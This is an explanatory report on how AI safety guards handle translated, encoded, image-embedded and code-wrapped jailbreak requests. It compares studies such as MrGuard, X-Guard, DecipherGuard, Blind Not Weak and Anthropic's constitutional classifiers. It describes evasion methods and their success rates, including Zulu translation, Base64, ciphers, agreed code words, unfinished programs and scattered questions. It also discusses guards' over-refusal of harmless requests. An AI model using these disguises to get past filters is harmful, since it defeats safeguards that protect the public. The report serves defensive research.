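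*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) used much less data and had the guard explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. It started with 30,000 English examples and added 6,000 in other languages. GPT-4o mini translated these, checked that each label still applied and wrote the explanations. A second stage of training used versions with local slang and references, starting with those closest in meaning to the English.

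On MultiJail, MrGuard scored 97.4 in the five languages it was trained on and 96.2 in others. In those other languages, WildGuard scored 50.8 and GuardReasoner scored 78.3. Both were trained only on English, but only GuardReasoner gives reasons. This fits OpenAI's finding that reasoning helps safety training carry over, though Llama Guard 3 scored 75.3 without reasoning, so it is not the only way to reach such scores. MultiJail consists of harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score very well.

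MrGuard also withstood the sandwich attack. Its score fell from 96.5 to 92.4, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 77.1 to 8.7.

The researchers rewarded MrGuard for reasoning in the user's language, so that users could follow its explanations. Without that reward, it reasoned mostly in English, and its accuracy was slightly higher on two of three benchmarks. X-Guard goes further and translates each text into English before judging it.

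### Agent guards and the language of the user

Before an AI agent takes an action, such as sending a payment, an agent guard reads the user's request and the steps so far and decides whether to allow the action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested whether these decisions depend on the language of the request. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 recorded steps, 352 of them unsafe, from agents working on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The steps come from only 58 different user instructions.

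The researchers translated each instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left everything else in English, including the agent's notes and the action to be judged. If a verdict changed, the translation or random variation must have caused it. To measure random variation, they used a placebo that changed only the spacing. They also reworded each instruction in English in six ways, including typing errors, a very polite style and a paraphrase by a person.

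The placebo was necessary because OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spaces differed. Without this control, researchers could have attributed such changes to language.

Translation affected most of the smaller guards among the 19 tested. For the nine with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the share of verdicts that changed exceeded the placebo's by an average of 1.5 percentage points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. The table shows the change in error rates for six guards, in percentage points. A dash means the researchers did not run the guard in that language.

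| Guard | Measure | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Unsafe steps caught | −3.1 | −4.5 | −4.3 | −3.7 | −7.4 |
| Safiron 8B | Unsafe steps caught | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Safe steps blocked | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | Safe steps blocked | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
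| Claude Sonnet 5 | Safe steps blocked | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Either measure | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had a statistically significant drop in the share of unsafe steps they caught. The largest drop was 7.4 points, for Nemotron Nano 9B, which missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps when the instruction was in Amharic. It already caught only 54% of them in English. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters more often made the opposite error, blocking more safe steps. The four guards built specifically for agents changed their verdicts most, but ShieldAgent's change was an improvement because it had been blocking 44% of safe steps in English.

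Rewording the instructions in English had less effect. For every general-purpose guard, the share of verdicts that changed was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than under the placebo.

The three frontier guards, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.2, shifted by about a point at most, but of the three, the researchers ran only Gemini in Swahili and Amharic. When they removed the user's request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. Its verdicts were based on the recorded steps, so its stability doesn't show how well it understands Amharic.

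The averages also hide large effects on individual instructions. When the researchers translated one question about Paris hotels into Turkish, the guard TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the steps that followed to blocking 92%. Because there are only 58 instructions, a few such cases can move a guard's average, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their error margins are probably too narrow.

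LinguaGuardBench tests whether a guard still stops a harmful action when the user's request is translated, not whether it recognises harmful text in translation. The user's instruction is usually innocent, and the dangerous action is the same in every version. For example, a user might ask in Turkish for a hotel, and an English web page might tell the agent to send money to a stranger. A guard could do well at stopping that payment and badly at catching a forbidden question about wax in Swahili, or the reverse. The setup is also somewhat artificial, since the agent's notes restate the request in English in about 60% of the steps. Some guards may have reacted to the mismatch between the two languages.

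### Testing practice and its gaps

AI developers described how they approach such testing in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The brief recommends practices but does not report how many companies follow them. It acknowledges that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, and that tests for the most dangerous subjects are especially concentrated in English.

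Government institutes have run broader tests on more ordinary harms. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an exercise with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering five kinds of harm, into ten languages. Protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest area, especially outside English. Automated judges' assessments differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu, so a developer that relies on an automated judge may not learn how its model behaves in those languages.

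The forum suggests testing a few priority languages in depth, giving others a basic check and setting a minimum standard for low-resource languages. For jailbreaks, it recommends testing a wider range of languages, because an attacker can choose any of them. It also advises developers to test the model and the finished product separately. When a harmful answer gets through in Telugu, developers often can't tell whether the model's refusals failed, the classifiers around it failed, or both, and each failure needs a different fix.

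Most existing tests translate English prompts, so they miss harms that have no English equivalent and phrasings that a native speaker would use but no translator would. The brief calls for tests that native speakers write from the start, and for attacks that combine language, script, dialect and technical jargon. It lists five patterns of failure, including mixed languages and unusual scripts, but not ciphers or encodings such as Base64, so a developer could follow it closely and still leave those untested.

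Dangerous subjects are the hardest to cover. Testing biology questions in Yoruba requires someone who knows both biology and the language. Export rules may limit who can read the prompts, and a commercial translation service could leak them. An attacker who pastes a request into a free translator faces none of these obstacles.

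## Screening a plain English copy of the request

A provider that cannot train its guard on every language and code can convert each incoming request into plain English and have an English guard judge the copy. The guard receives only the copy, while the model answers the original. A poor conversion therefore doesn't change what the model answers, whereas it can garble an honest user's request if the provider replaces the original with the copy. Each of the design's four steps can fail.

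| Step | What happens to the wax question in Zulu | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Software recognises the text as Zulu | It picks the wrong language, or takes a code for noise |
| Convert | A translator produces "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" | It loses the meaning, refuses to translate or has no rule for this form |
| Classify | An English guard judges the translation | It misses the harm, or blocks a harmless request |
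| Pass on | The model receives the original Zulu | The model interprets the original differently from the translator |

The first step determines which converter runs, so a mistake there affects every later step. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a fast input filter, finds Base64 by checking four characters at a time for symbols that Base64 allows. It then decodes what it finds and classifies the result. The word "wick" also consists of four allowed symbols, but it decodes to gibberish. The filter's developers acknowledge that legitimate prompts can contain the same patterns.

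### Canonicalise first, then check

Web developers have long had a rule for this problem, which is to convert an input to its canonical form before checking it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check the input first. In its example, a program should open only files whose path starts with "/safe_dir/". An attacker asks for "/safe_dir/../", in which the two dots mean "go up one folder". The path passes the check because it starts with the right text, but the program then resolves it to "/", the top folder of the disk.

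MITRE adds that a program should not decode the same input twice, because the second decoding can produce something dangerous after the check. This is hard to guarantee with a language model. If a decoded request contains another encoded passage and an instruction to decode it, the model may well do so. The guard then needs to decode as many layers as the model will before checking the request.

MITRE's corrected program checks the resolved file path and then uses that same path, whereas a chatbot that screens a plain English copy of a request checks the copy but answers the original. A file path also has only one resolved form, which the same code computes every time, while a Zulu sentence can be translated into English in many ways.

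The catalogue calls the resulting weakness "interpretation conflict". *CWE-436* (2006) describes it as one product handling an input differently from another and then acting on a false picture of the other's state. The classic case is a system that monitors network traffic for attacks. Operating systems varied widely in how they handled unusual packets of data, so the monitoring system often couldn't tell how a particular computer would interpret them. Similarly, a translator might render a Zulu phrase as "candlelight" where the chatbot's model interprets it as "candle wax", and an attacker can search for such phrases.

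A provider can narrow the difference between how the converter and the chatbot handle a request by using the chatbot's own model as the converter. The converter can then process, at least partly, any form of text that the chatbot can answer. Some difference remains because the model may treat a request differently when told to restate it than when told to answer it.

### Translating comments before classifying them

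*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison between translating text before classifying it and classifying it in its original language, though it covers toxic comments rather than requests to chatbots. It combined five translation systems with nine ways of detecting toxicity and tested the resulting pipelines in 17 languages. People wrote and labelled all the comments.

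Providers often have no labelled examples in a given language, so the main comparison used classifiers trained on a different kind of data from the test data. In 13 of 16 languages, the best pipeline that translated into English first beat the best one that did not. The table gives the AUC for some languages.

| Language | Best without translation | Best with translation |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 |
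| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so translation's wins in Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada and Tamil have no practical value. All four come from one dataset, as does Hindi, and every pipeline reported for them scored below chance. This is odd because the researchers had picked the best of many combinations for each language. The dataset's labels may not mean the same thing as the classifiers' labels. Translation won in nine of the ten languages where at least one pipeline beat chance, which supports the method better than the overall count of wins does.

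Translation has less of an advantage over a classifier trained on the same kind of comments as the test. Seven languages had such a classifier, and translation beat it in only three of them.

The gain from translation generally rose with the translator's quality and the amount of web text in the language. This is a problem for a provider because the languages that translators handle worst are often ones that its other safeguards also cover poorly. Amharic was an exception, with the least web text of the 17 languages but a rise in AUC from 0.88 to 0.99 after translation.

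Some translators, including Llama 3.1 8B, a general chat model with refusal training, also refused to translate some of the toxic comments. If the guard receives only the refusal, it will find nothing wrong. Bell and colleagues trained the model further on ordinary translation, which lowered its refusal rate in every language. People checked a sample of comments that the original model had seemed to refuse and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. The retraining improved detection mainly in languages with plenty of data, and it could make detection worse in the others. A provider could also treat a refusal as a warning sign and send the request to a stricter check.

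These results are only a rough guide to how well the design works in a chatbot. Nobody wrote the comments to get past a filter, and a single word is often enough to identify an insult, whereas a request for dangerous instructions can be polite.

### X-Guard and 132 languages

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) is a version of this design built specifically for chatbots. The system detects the language, translates anything that is not English, and passes the English text to a guard model with 3 billion parameters, which writes a short assessment before giving a verdict. The translation model, mBART-50, originally covered about 50 languages, and the researchers extended it to 132 with a million machine-translated examples.

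Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on 500 texts, each in 132 languages. It labelled 97.2% of the English texts correctly but only 70.4% across all the languages, so its error rate was about ten times as high. Since the same guard judges every text, nearly all of the drop must come from the steps before it. They traced the low scores in several languages to particular translation failures.

The researchers' training raised the translator's BLEU scores from 3.6 to 19.1 out of 100 for translations from the new languages, and from 22.6 to 39.7 for those from languages it already covered, so a large gap remained between the two groups. Adding many languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each of them, and the researchers suggest using separate translators for particular languages. A provider with a stronger translator would presumably do better than 70.4%, though nobody has repeated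 this test with one.

X-Guard also handled mixed languages fairly well. The researchers tested it on 100 sandwich prompts, half of them entirely harmless. X-Guard, which translates each prompt piece by piece, classified 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which judges the original text.

### What literal translation loses

X-Guard's test texts were themselves machine translations of English, so they contained little that would be hard to translate back. Real users write slang, and Upadhayay and Behzadan expect X-Guard to miss it, along with harm specific to one culture. Suppose Zulu speakers called spilled wax "the candle's tears", and a user asked how to get them out of a tablecloth. A literal translation would give the guard a question about tears, while a chat model that had learned the phrase from the web would explain how to remove the wax.

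People also write languages in unexpected scripts. Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters, and a language detector may not recognise the text as Hindi. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested current guards on such text, using hate-speech cases that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. The hateful cases contained no slurs or open insults, and the harmless ones were designed to resemble hate speech.

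| Guard | Measure | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Hateful cases missed | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless cases flagged | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| PolyGuard | Hateful cases missed | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
| PolyGuard | Harmless cases flagged | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |

Both guards could barely separate hateful from harmless cases in Arabic and Latin-script Hindi, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.59, although PolyGuard's training data included both languages. A larger guard improved the results in the other nine languages but hardly changed them in these two. The guards were run on the original text, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work on a translation. Both guards are also designed to screen requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety-detection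 systems, but the systems and test cases they used are public.

### Refusing languages that the guard cannot handle

A provider could also stop the Zulu attack by refusing every request in a language that its guard doesn't support. Llama Guard 3 officially supports only eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A chatbot limited to those would turn away anyone writing in Arabic, Swahili, Bengali or Mandarin Chinese.

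An average over-refusal rate would hide much of the harm done by refusing every request in an unsupported language. If 2% of a chatbot's harmless requests are in unsupported languages, refusing all of them raises the overall rate by no more than two percentage points, but the rate for people writing in those languages is 100%. The policy protects them from harmful answers to innocent questions, such as the unsafe replies about self-harm that a Bengali speaker might otherwise get, but it also withholds every useful answer.

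Test results are also an unreliable basis for deciding which languages to exclude. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages in which a guard had the same 10% error rate. With 100 test cases per language, the measured error rates for the best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, by chance alone. With 400 cases each, the difference was 4.6 points. A provider that excludes the language with the worst result may therefore be excluding one that its guard handles as well as any other.

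A language restriction also does not stop ciphers, verse or code whose underlying text is English. It depends on the same language detector as translation and has the same trouble with mixed speech such as Nigerian Pidgin. A less drastic policy would let an older, weaker model answer in the unsupported languages, much as Anthropic does with flagged cybersecurity requests.

### Decoders for known codes

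For public codes, the converter can be a short program. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for customer-service chatbots, developed with Transurban, an Australian toll-road company. The filter first tries to decode the request as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the text is Zulu and, if so, sends it to Google Translate. Otherwise it tries every letter shift and keeps the version that looks most like English. Llama Guard, with some extra training on jailbreaks, then judges the result.

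The filter blocked 94% of 18,790 jailbreak prompts, made by applying ten kinds of attack to 1,879 harmful requests. The best of four existing guards blocked 58%. Decoding contributed less to the improvement than the extra training did. In a test that removed one component at a time, the block rate fell from 92.3% to 73.7% without the decoder and to 57.7% without the extra training. The decoder covers only three forms, and the attacks also included role-play templates in plain English, so it could help against fewer of them.

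As published, the program also stops after one conversion. A Zulu request encoded in Base64 would come out in Zulu, and the guard would have to judge it without an English translation. The program has no rule for Xhosa, Morse code or a randomly reshuffled alphabet.

When a system cannot decode something, it can ask a person. *ClawGuard* (2026), which protects AI agents that run commands on a computer, removes common disguises from each command and checks the plain version against its rules. It asks the user to approve any command that was heavily disguised, even if no rule forbids it. Asking for approval can protect the user when an outsider has hidden the command in a web page, but it doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and can approve the command.

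#### Guards that cannot decode and guards that do not act

A guard that misses an encoded attack may have detected the harm internally and still returned "safe", so the miss doesn't prove that the guard needs a decoder. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this from a failure to decode the request. They tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in 19 encodings. They trained a probe on the guards' activations for plain text and applied it unchanged to the encoded text.

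At first the probe seemed to detect harmful content in 17 of the encodings for one guard and 12 for the other. Much of this apparent detection was false, because harmful and harmless requests differed in length and the probe could use that to tell them apart. After the researchers controlled for length and other false signals, only four encodings per guard remained.

The guards most clearly failed to act on detected harm when the text had invisible characters between its letters. Even under the strictest check, the probe detected harm in 8 of the 100 requests that Llama Guard passed as safe, and in 7 of those that WildGuard passed. More safety training could correct such cases, but so could simply deleting the invisible characters. For real ciphers, adding a decoder is a safer choice than more safety training, because neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests and the probe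 could not show whether either had decoded anything.

### Eleven disguises and five guards

*Blind, Not Weak*, a July 2026 study, is the most thorough test of screening a decoded copy. It covers models that accept images as well as text, and its code collects eleven ways to encode a request. Five rewrite the request as set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 or an unfinished computer program. The other six put it into a picture, for example as a numbered list, a flowchart or pale grey writing on white.

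Zhang and colleagues protected two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, with five guards in turn. In the basic design, the protected model transcribes any image, restates the whole request in a sentence or two of plain English, and gives that copy to the guard. If the guard approves, the model answers the original request.

#### What transcription adds

Four of the guards accept only text. They blocked 0% of the attacks that put the harmful request in a picture and paired it with harmless text. Transcribing the pictures raised the share blocked to between 67% and 90%, depending on the guard. The increase in harmless requests blocked also varied by guard. The next table shows how much the share of image requests blocked rose when each guard received the raw transcription.

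| Guard | Attacks blocked (points) | Harmless requests blocked (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, which already accepts images | +17 | +28 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 gained similar coverage, but WildGuard blocked nearly eight times as many additional harmless requests. Transcription lets a guard read the text, but how well harmful requests are then separated from harmless ones depends on the guard.

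Restating the transcript in plain English had a different effect on screening for image attacks. It mostly reduced false alarms, but it also made the guard miss more attacks. In a more detailed test, WildGuard blocked 92% of attacks and 69% of harmless requests when it received the raw transcript, and about 69% and 48% when it received the restatement. The raw transcript contained 80% of the main words of the original request, while the restatement contained only 40%.

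#### What an attacker can still achieve

The results look worse when an attacker can try all eleven disguises and keep whichever works. With no guard, at least one disguise succeeded for 89 of the 100 harmful requests on Qwen2.5-VL and 94 on InternVL3. The table shows how far the defences lowered this rate on Qwen2.5-VL. With re-screening, the guard also checks the text as it was before decoding, and blocks the request if either version looks harmful.

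| Guard | Success, guard alone | Success, with decoding | Success, with re-screening | Harmless requests refused, guard alone | Harmless requests refused, with re-screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44% | 62% |

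On Qwen2.5-VL, the lowest attack success rate with decoding was 68%, no better than the 66% with Llama Guard 3 alone. On InternVL3, decoding lowered the best result from 82% to 70%. Re-screening lowered the success rate for all ten combinations of guard and model, to between 43% and 69%. But with WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and GuardReasoner-VL, it also caused the two models to refuse between 83% and 91% of the harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 is more permissive, so Qwen2.5-VL refused far fewer of the harmless requests with it, but nearly half of the harmful ones still got through.

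Averaging over the eleven attacks would have hidden most of this, because different disguises work on different requests. Even without decoding, the average attack succeeded only 17% to 20% of the time against the best single guard.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. SemanticSmooth, the defence that takes a vote over several rewrites of a request, was tested with five rewrites and with ten. Using ten rewrites instead of five lowered the average success rate from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the best-of-suite rate from 81% to 83%.

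### Why code and scattered text get through

Decoding made eight or nine of the eleven disguises much less effective. Most of the remaining successes came from two that it didn't weaken as much, the unfinished program and a grid of questions in an image.

The first places the harmful request inside a program and asks the model to complete it. Guards blocked 97.4% of the harmful requests in plain text, but only 43.4% of the same requests inside the program. Restating the program in prose lowered the rate further, to between 18% and 27%, probably because the harm lies in what the finished program would contain. A program whose missing part is a list of ways to lift wax might be restated as "complete a function that fills a list with cleaning steps", which no rule forbids.

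This accounts for the odd result with Llama Guard 3, which became less safe when the researchers added decoding. Unlike the other guards, it had blocked 94% of the harmful requests in program form on Qwen2.5-VL, but it blocked 21% after decoding. It had blocked so many partly because of their format, since it also flagged 61% of harmless requests in program form, compared with 10% in plain text.

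The grid disguise splits a request into three smaller questions and places them among nine harmless ones. One cell might ask what candles consist of, another what dissolves that substance and a third how linen reacts, while the rest ask about football or the weather. A summary of one or two sentences rarely reconnects the three questions, so WildGuard blocked only 29% of these requests after decoding. When it also checked the full transcription, it blocked 84%. Re-screening therefore makes up for detail lost in the summary, but it helps much less with the unfinished program, because the text before decoding is the same program that most guards had already missed.

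The study's results for decoding depend heavily on one attack, the unfinished program. With all eleven disguises included, and after correction for the number of comparisons, decoding did not produce a statistically reliable drop in the best-of-suite rate for any of the ten combinations, while re-screening produced one for eight. When the researchers left out the unfinished program, decoding produced a reliable drop for nine combinations and re-screening for only two. A provider that could block program-completion attacks some other way would therefore benefit much more from decoding.

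### How far the results apply

The over-refusal rates were measured on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones, so they do not predict refusal rates for ordinary traffic. Before the researchers added any guard, Qwen2.5-VL refused 25.8% of these requests and InternVL3 refused 59.8%. Production systems can do much better on other tests, as GPT-6 Astra did on SecureBio's. The increases caused by the defence are more useful to a provider than the totals. On Qwen2.5-VL, re-screening with WildGuard raised the refusal rate by 57.5 percentage points above the model's own, while re-screening with Llama Guard 3 raised it by 9.7.

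Both protected models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they also did the decoding. They never restated a Base64 request correctly, so the study provides little evidence about models that can decode Base64 fluently. The researchers also tried a decoder ten times larger on nine of the disguises, and the trade-off between safety and over-refusal remained. Changing the wording of the decoding instruction moved the best-of-suite rate by as much as 17 points, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern, which held when the researchers repeated the whole experiment on 100 new requests.

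The fixed set of attacks probably understates what an attacker could do, since adding a disguise can never lower the best-of-suite rate. The classical Chinese disguise, one of the eleven, was also weaker than intended because the translating model refused 26 of the 100 requests, and the researchers sent its refusal messages in place of those attacks. Excluding this disguise changed the best-of-suite rates by at most six points.

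### What the copy fixes and what it moves

A plain English copy lets a guard trained on English screen requests it can't read in their original form, such as text inside an image, text in a public code with a known rule, or text in a language that translators handle well. The provider then doesn't have to collect examples of harm in every form.

When a filter screens a plain English copy of a request, the attacker's best option is a form that the converter damages but the model still understands, such as an unfinished program, a question scattered in pieces or local slang. Zhang and colleagues built three new attacks on their own pipeline, and the ones that split a request to get past re-screening were weak even with no defence in place. This is somewhat reassuring, because what confuses the converter may also confuse the model. But an attacker who could adjust each attempt after seeing the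 last result succeeded 5.4 times as often as one who could not.

Closing those routes as well leads the system to refuse more harmless requests. None of the 30 combinations of guard, model and defence brought the best-of-suite rate to 40% or lower while keeping over-refusal below 70%. Adjusting the guards' strictness reduced either successful attacks or over-refusal only by increasing the other. The most promising addition was a different kind of defence. Decoding and SemanticSmooth tended to fail on different requests, and using both cut the success rate to 30% in the one combination tested, though the system still refused 84% of the harmless requests.

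## Screening the answer and the model's internal state

When a disguised request gets past the input filter, the provider can still catch the attack by screening the answer, because a useful answer must contain the forbidden information in some form the attacker can read. If the model answers a poem about wax with ordinary cleaning instructions, an output filter can stop them without interpreting the poem.

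The second check helps most when it misses different attacks from the first. Suppose an input filter misses 40% of attacks and an output filter misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 8% of attacks get past both. But if the misses overlap, for example because the model answers Zulu requests in Zulu and neither filter handles Zulu, as many as 20% get through.

### When the answer is disguised too

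Attackers can get the same attack past multiple filters by asking for a disguised answer, as CipherChat did. An attacker could also agree on code words with the model, such as "snow" for wax and "the meadow" for the tablecloth. The model then writes, "Lay blotting paper on the meadow and warm it until the snow soaks in." An output filter that checks only the answer would treat this as odd gardening advice and miss that it explains how to remove wax from a tablecloth.

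| Form of the answer | Filter that checks only the answer | Same filter after conversion to plain English | Guard that also receives the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Works if its training covered Zulu | Works if the translation is good | Works if its training covered Zulu |
| Base64 | Works if it can decode Base64 | Works | Works if it can decode Base64 |
| Private cipher taught in the conversation | Receives nonsense | The converter lacks the rule | Has the rule but must apply it |
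| Agreed code words | Receives harmless text | No change, since the text is already English | Has the agreement but must connect it to the answer |

Conversion to plain English therefore helps with languages and public codes, but not with a disguise that only the conversation explains.

### Translating an answer as it appears

Researchers often convert answers to English when grading attacks afterwards. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers*, a language model turned disguised answers, such as Base64 text, into plain English, and a second step then checked them for specific harmful details. Delay did not matter there because nobody was waiting to read the answers, but a chatbot normally shows its text as the model writes it.

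A program can decode Base64 almost instantly, four characters at a time. A translator has to wait for more text, because a Turkish or Japanese sentence often ends with its verb. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, a sentence has 40 tokens, and translating and judging it takes half a second. The user then waits 1.3 seconds for the first sentence, and the rest follow at the normal pace if the translator keeps up. Holding back a whole 600-token answer would make the user wait more than 12 seconds.

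The provider could show the text immediately and cut it off once the filter flags it, but the attacker would keep whatever had already appeared. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. One report appeared to show a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

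Anthropic's researchers trained the classifiers in their first system on disguised text instead of having the system translate anything during a conversation. They generated examples from the written constitution, then had models translate and paraphrase them or apply known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Training on more kinds of disguise generally made the classifiers more robust.

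After every token, the output filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. Because it does not receive the request, the researchers trained the input filter to block requests that try to set up a code or that ask for an answer nobody could understand without the request. This can stop the "snow" attack at the point where the user and the model agree on the code, though it may also block someone inventing a cipher for a puzzle.

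The researchers ran an automated test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts on chemical-weapons questions, using disguises they had left out of the classifiers' training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The result is good evidence that classifiers can learn to recognise unfamiliar disguises, but it combines many kinds of attack and includes no separate rate for translation.

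About 183 active participants also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have deployed it. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later Anthropic paper, acknowledges that the company's bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

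A sample of the participants' prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. These rates roughly measure what each layer contributed.

### Judging the answer together with the request

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper, describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers scattered a request through a large harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". Both kinds of attack exploited the use of separate filters, one checking only the request and the other only the answer.

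The disguises also made the model less accurate. The researchers tried two of these attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would give 25%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that this loss of accuracy, called the jailbreak tax, is smaller for stronger models, partly because they can decode ciphers that weaker ones cannot.

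Anthropic replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier. It checks the request alone, then rechecks the conversation after each batch of tokens the model writes. In the wax example, it receives both the agreement that wax is "snow" and the advice about getting snow out of the meadow. It also has another chance to detect a scattered request, because the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its answer.

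The researchers ran the existing input filter, which could already recognise ciphers, on the answer as well, rather than training a new guard. This filter is a larger model than the old output filter, so the safeguards needed 50% more computation.

### A two-stage cascade

To bring the cost down, the researchers arranged two guards in a cascade, a cheap one followed by an expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

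cost = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. False alarms at the first stage cost computing time but do not lead to refusals, so the provider can make that stage very sensitive.

In the first version, a small language model screened all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. The system used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, although much of the reduction came from a newer model and better engineering. The small model accounted for about 77% of the system's compute, so the researchers looked for a first stage that needed less.

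### The linear probe

They chose a linear probe, which applies a weighted sum to the activations that the chatbot's model has already computed. For each token t, the probe calculates a score

z_t = w · a_t + b,

where a_t is the list of activations from all layers, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. It then averages the scores of the last M tokens and turns the average into a probability:

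z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

P(harmful) = σ(z̄_t).

The researchers set M to 16. The averaging, or smoothing, keeps a single alarming word from triggering the guard. Suppose one token scores 12 and the 15 before it each score −2. Without smoothing, the probability of harm would jump to nearly 100%, but the average score of −1.1 gives a probability of about 25%. If all 16 tokens scored 2, the consistent evidence would raise the probability to 88%. The deployed system uses a running average that favours recent tokens instead of the exact average, because it needs to store only one number.

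Training has to deal with another problem. The researchers label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but a harmful answer usually begins innocently, perhaps with a sentence about what candles are made of. If the probe had to call every token of that answer harmful, it would learn to distrust harmless introductions. The researchers therefore weight the error at each token by

weight_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ),

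where the sum runs over all scored positions s and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions where the probe sees little harm count for almost nothing, so it can score the introduction as harmless and still learn from the dangerous part. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts a heavy penalty on any confident false alarm. Attacks succeeded most often when the researchers left out both the smoothing and the weighting.

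The probe costs very little to run. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score combines both guards:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. The mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, but this matters less in a first stage.

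### What the red-teaming found

Paid participants attacked all four systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the older system |
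|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150% |
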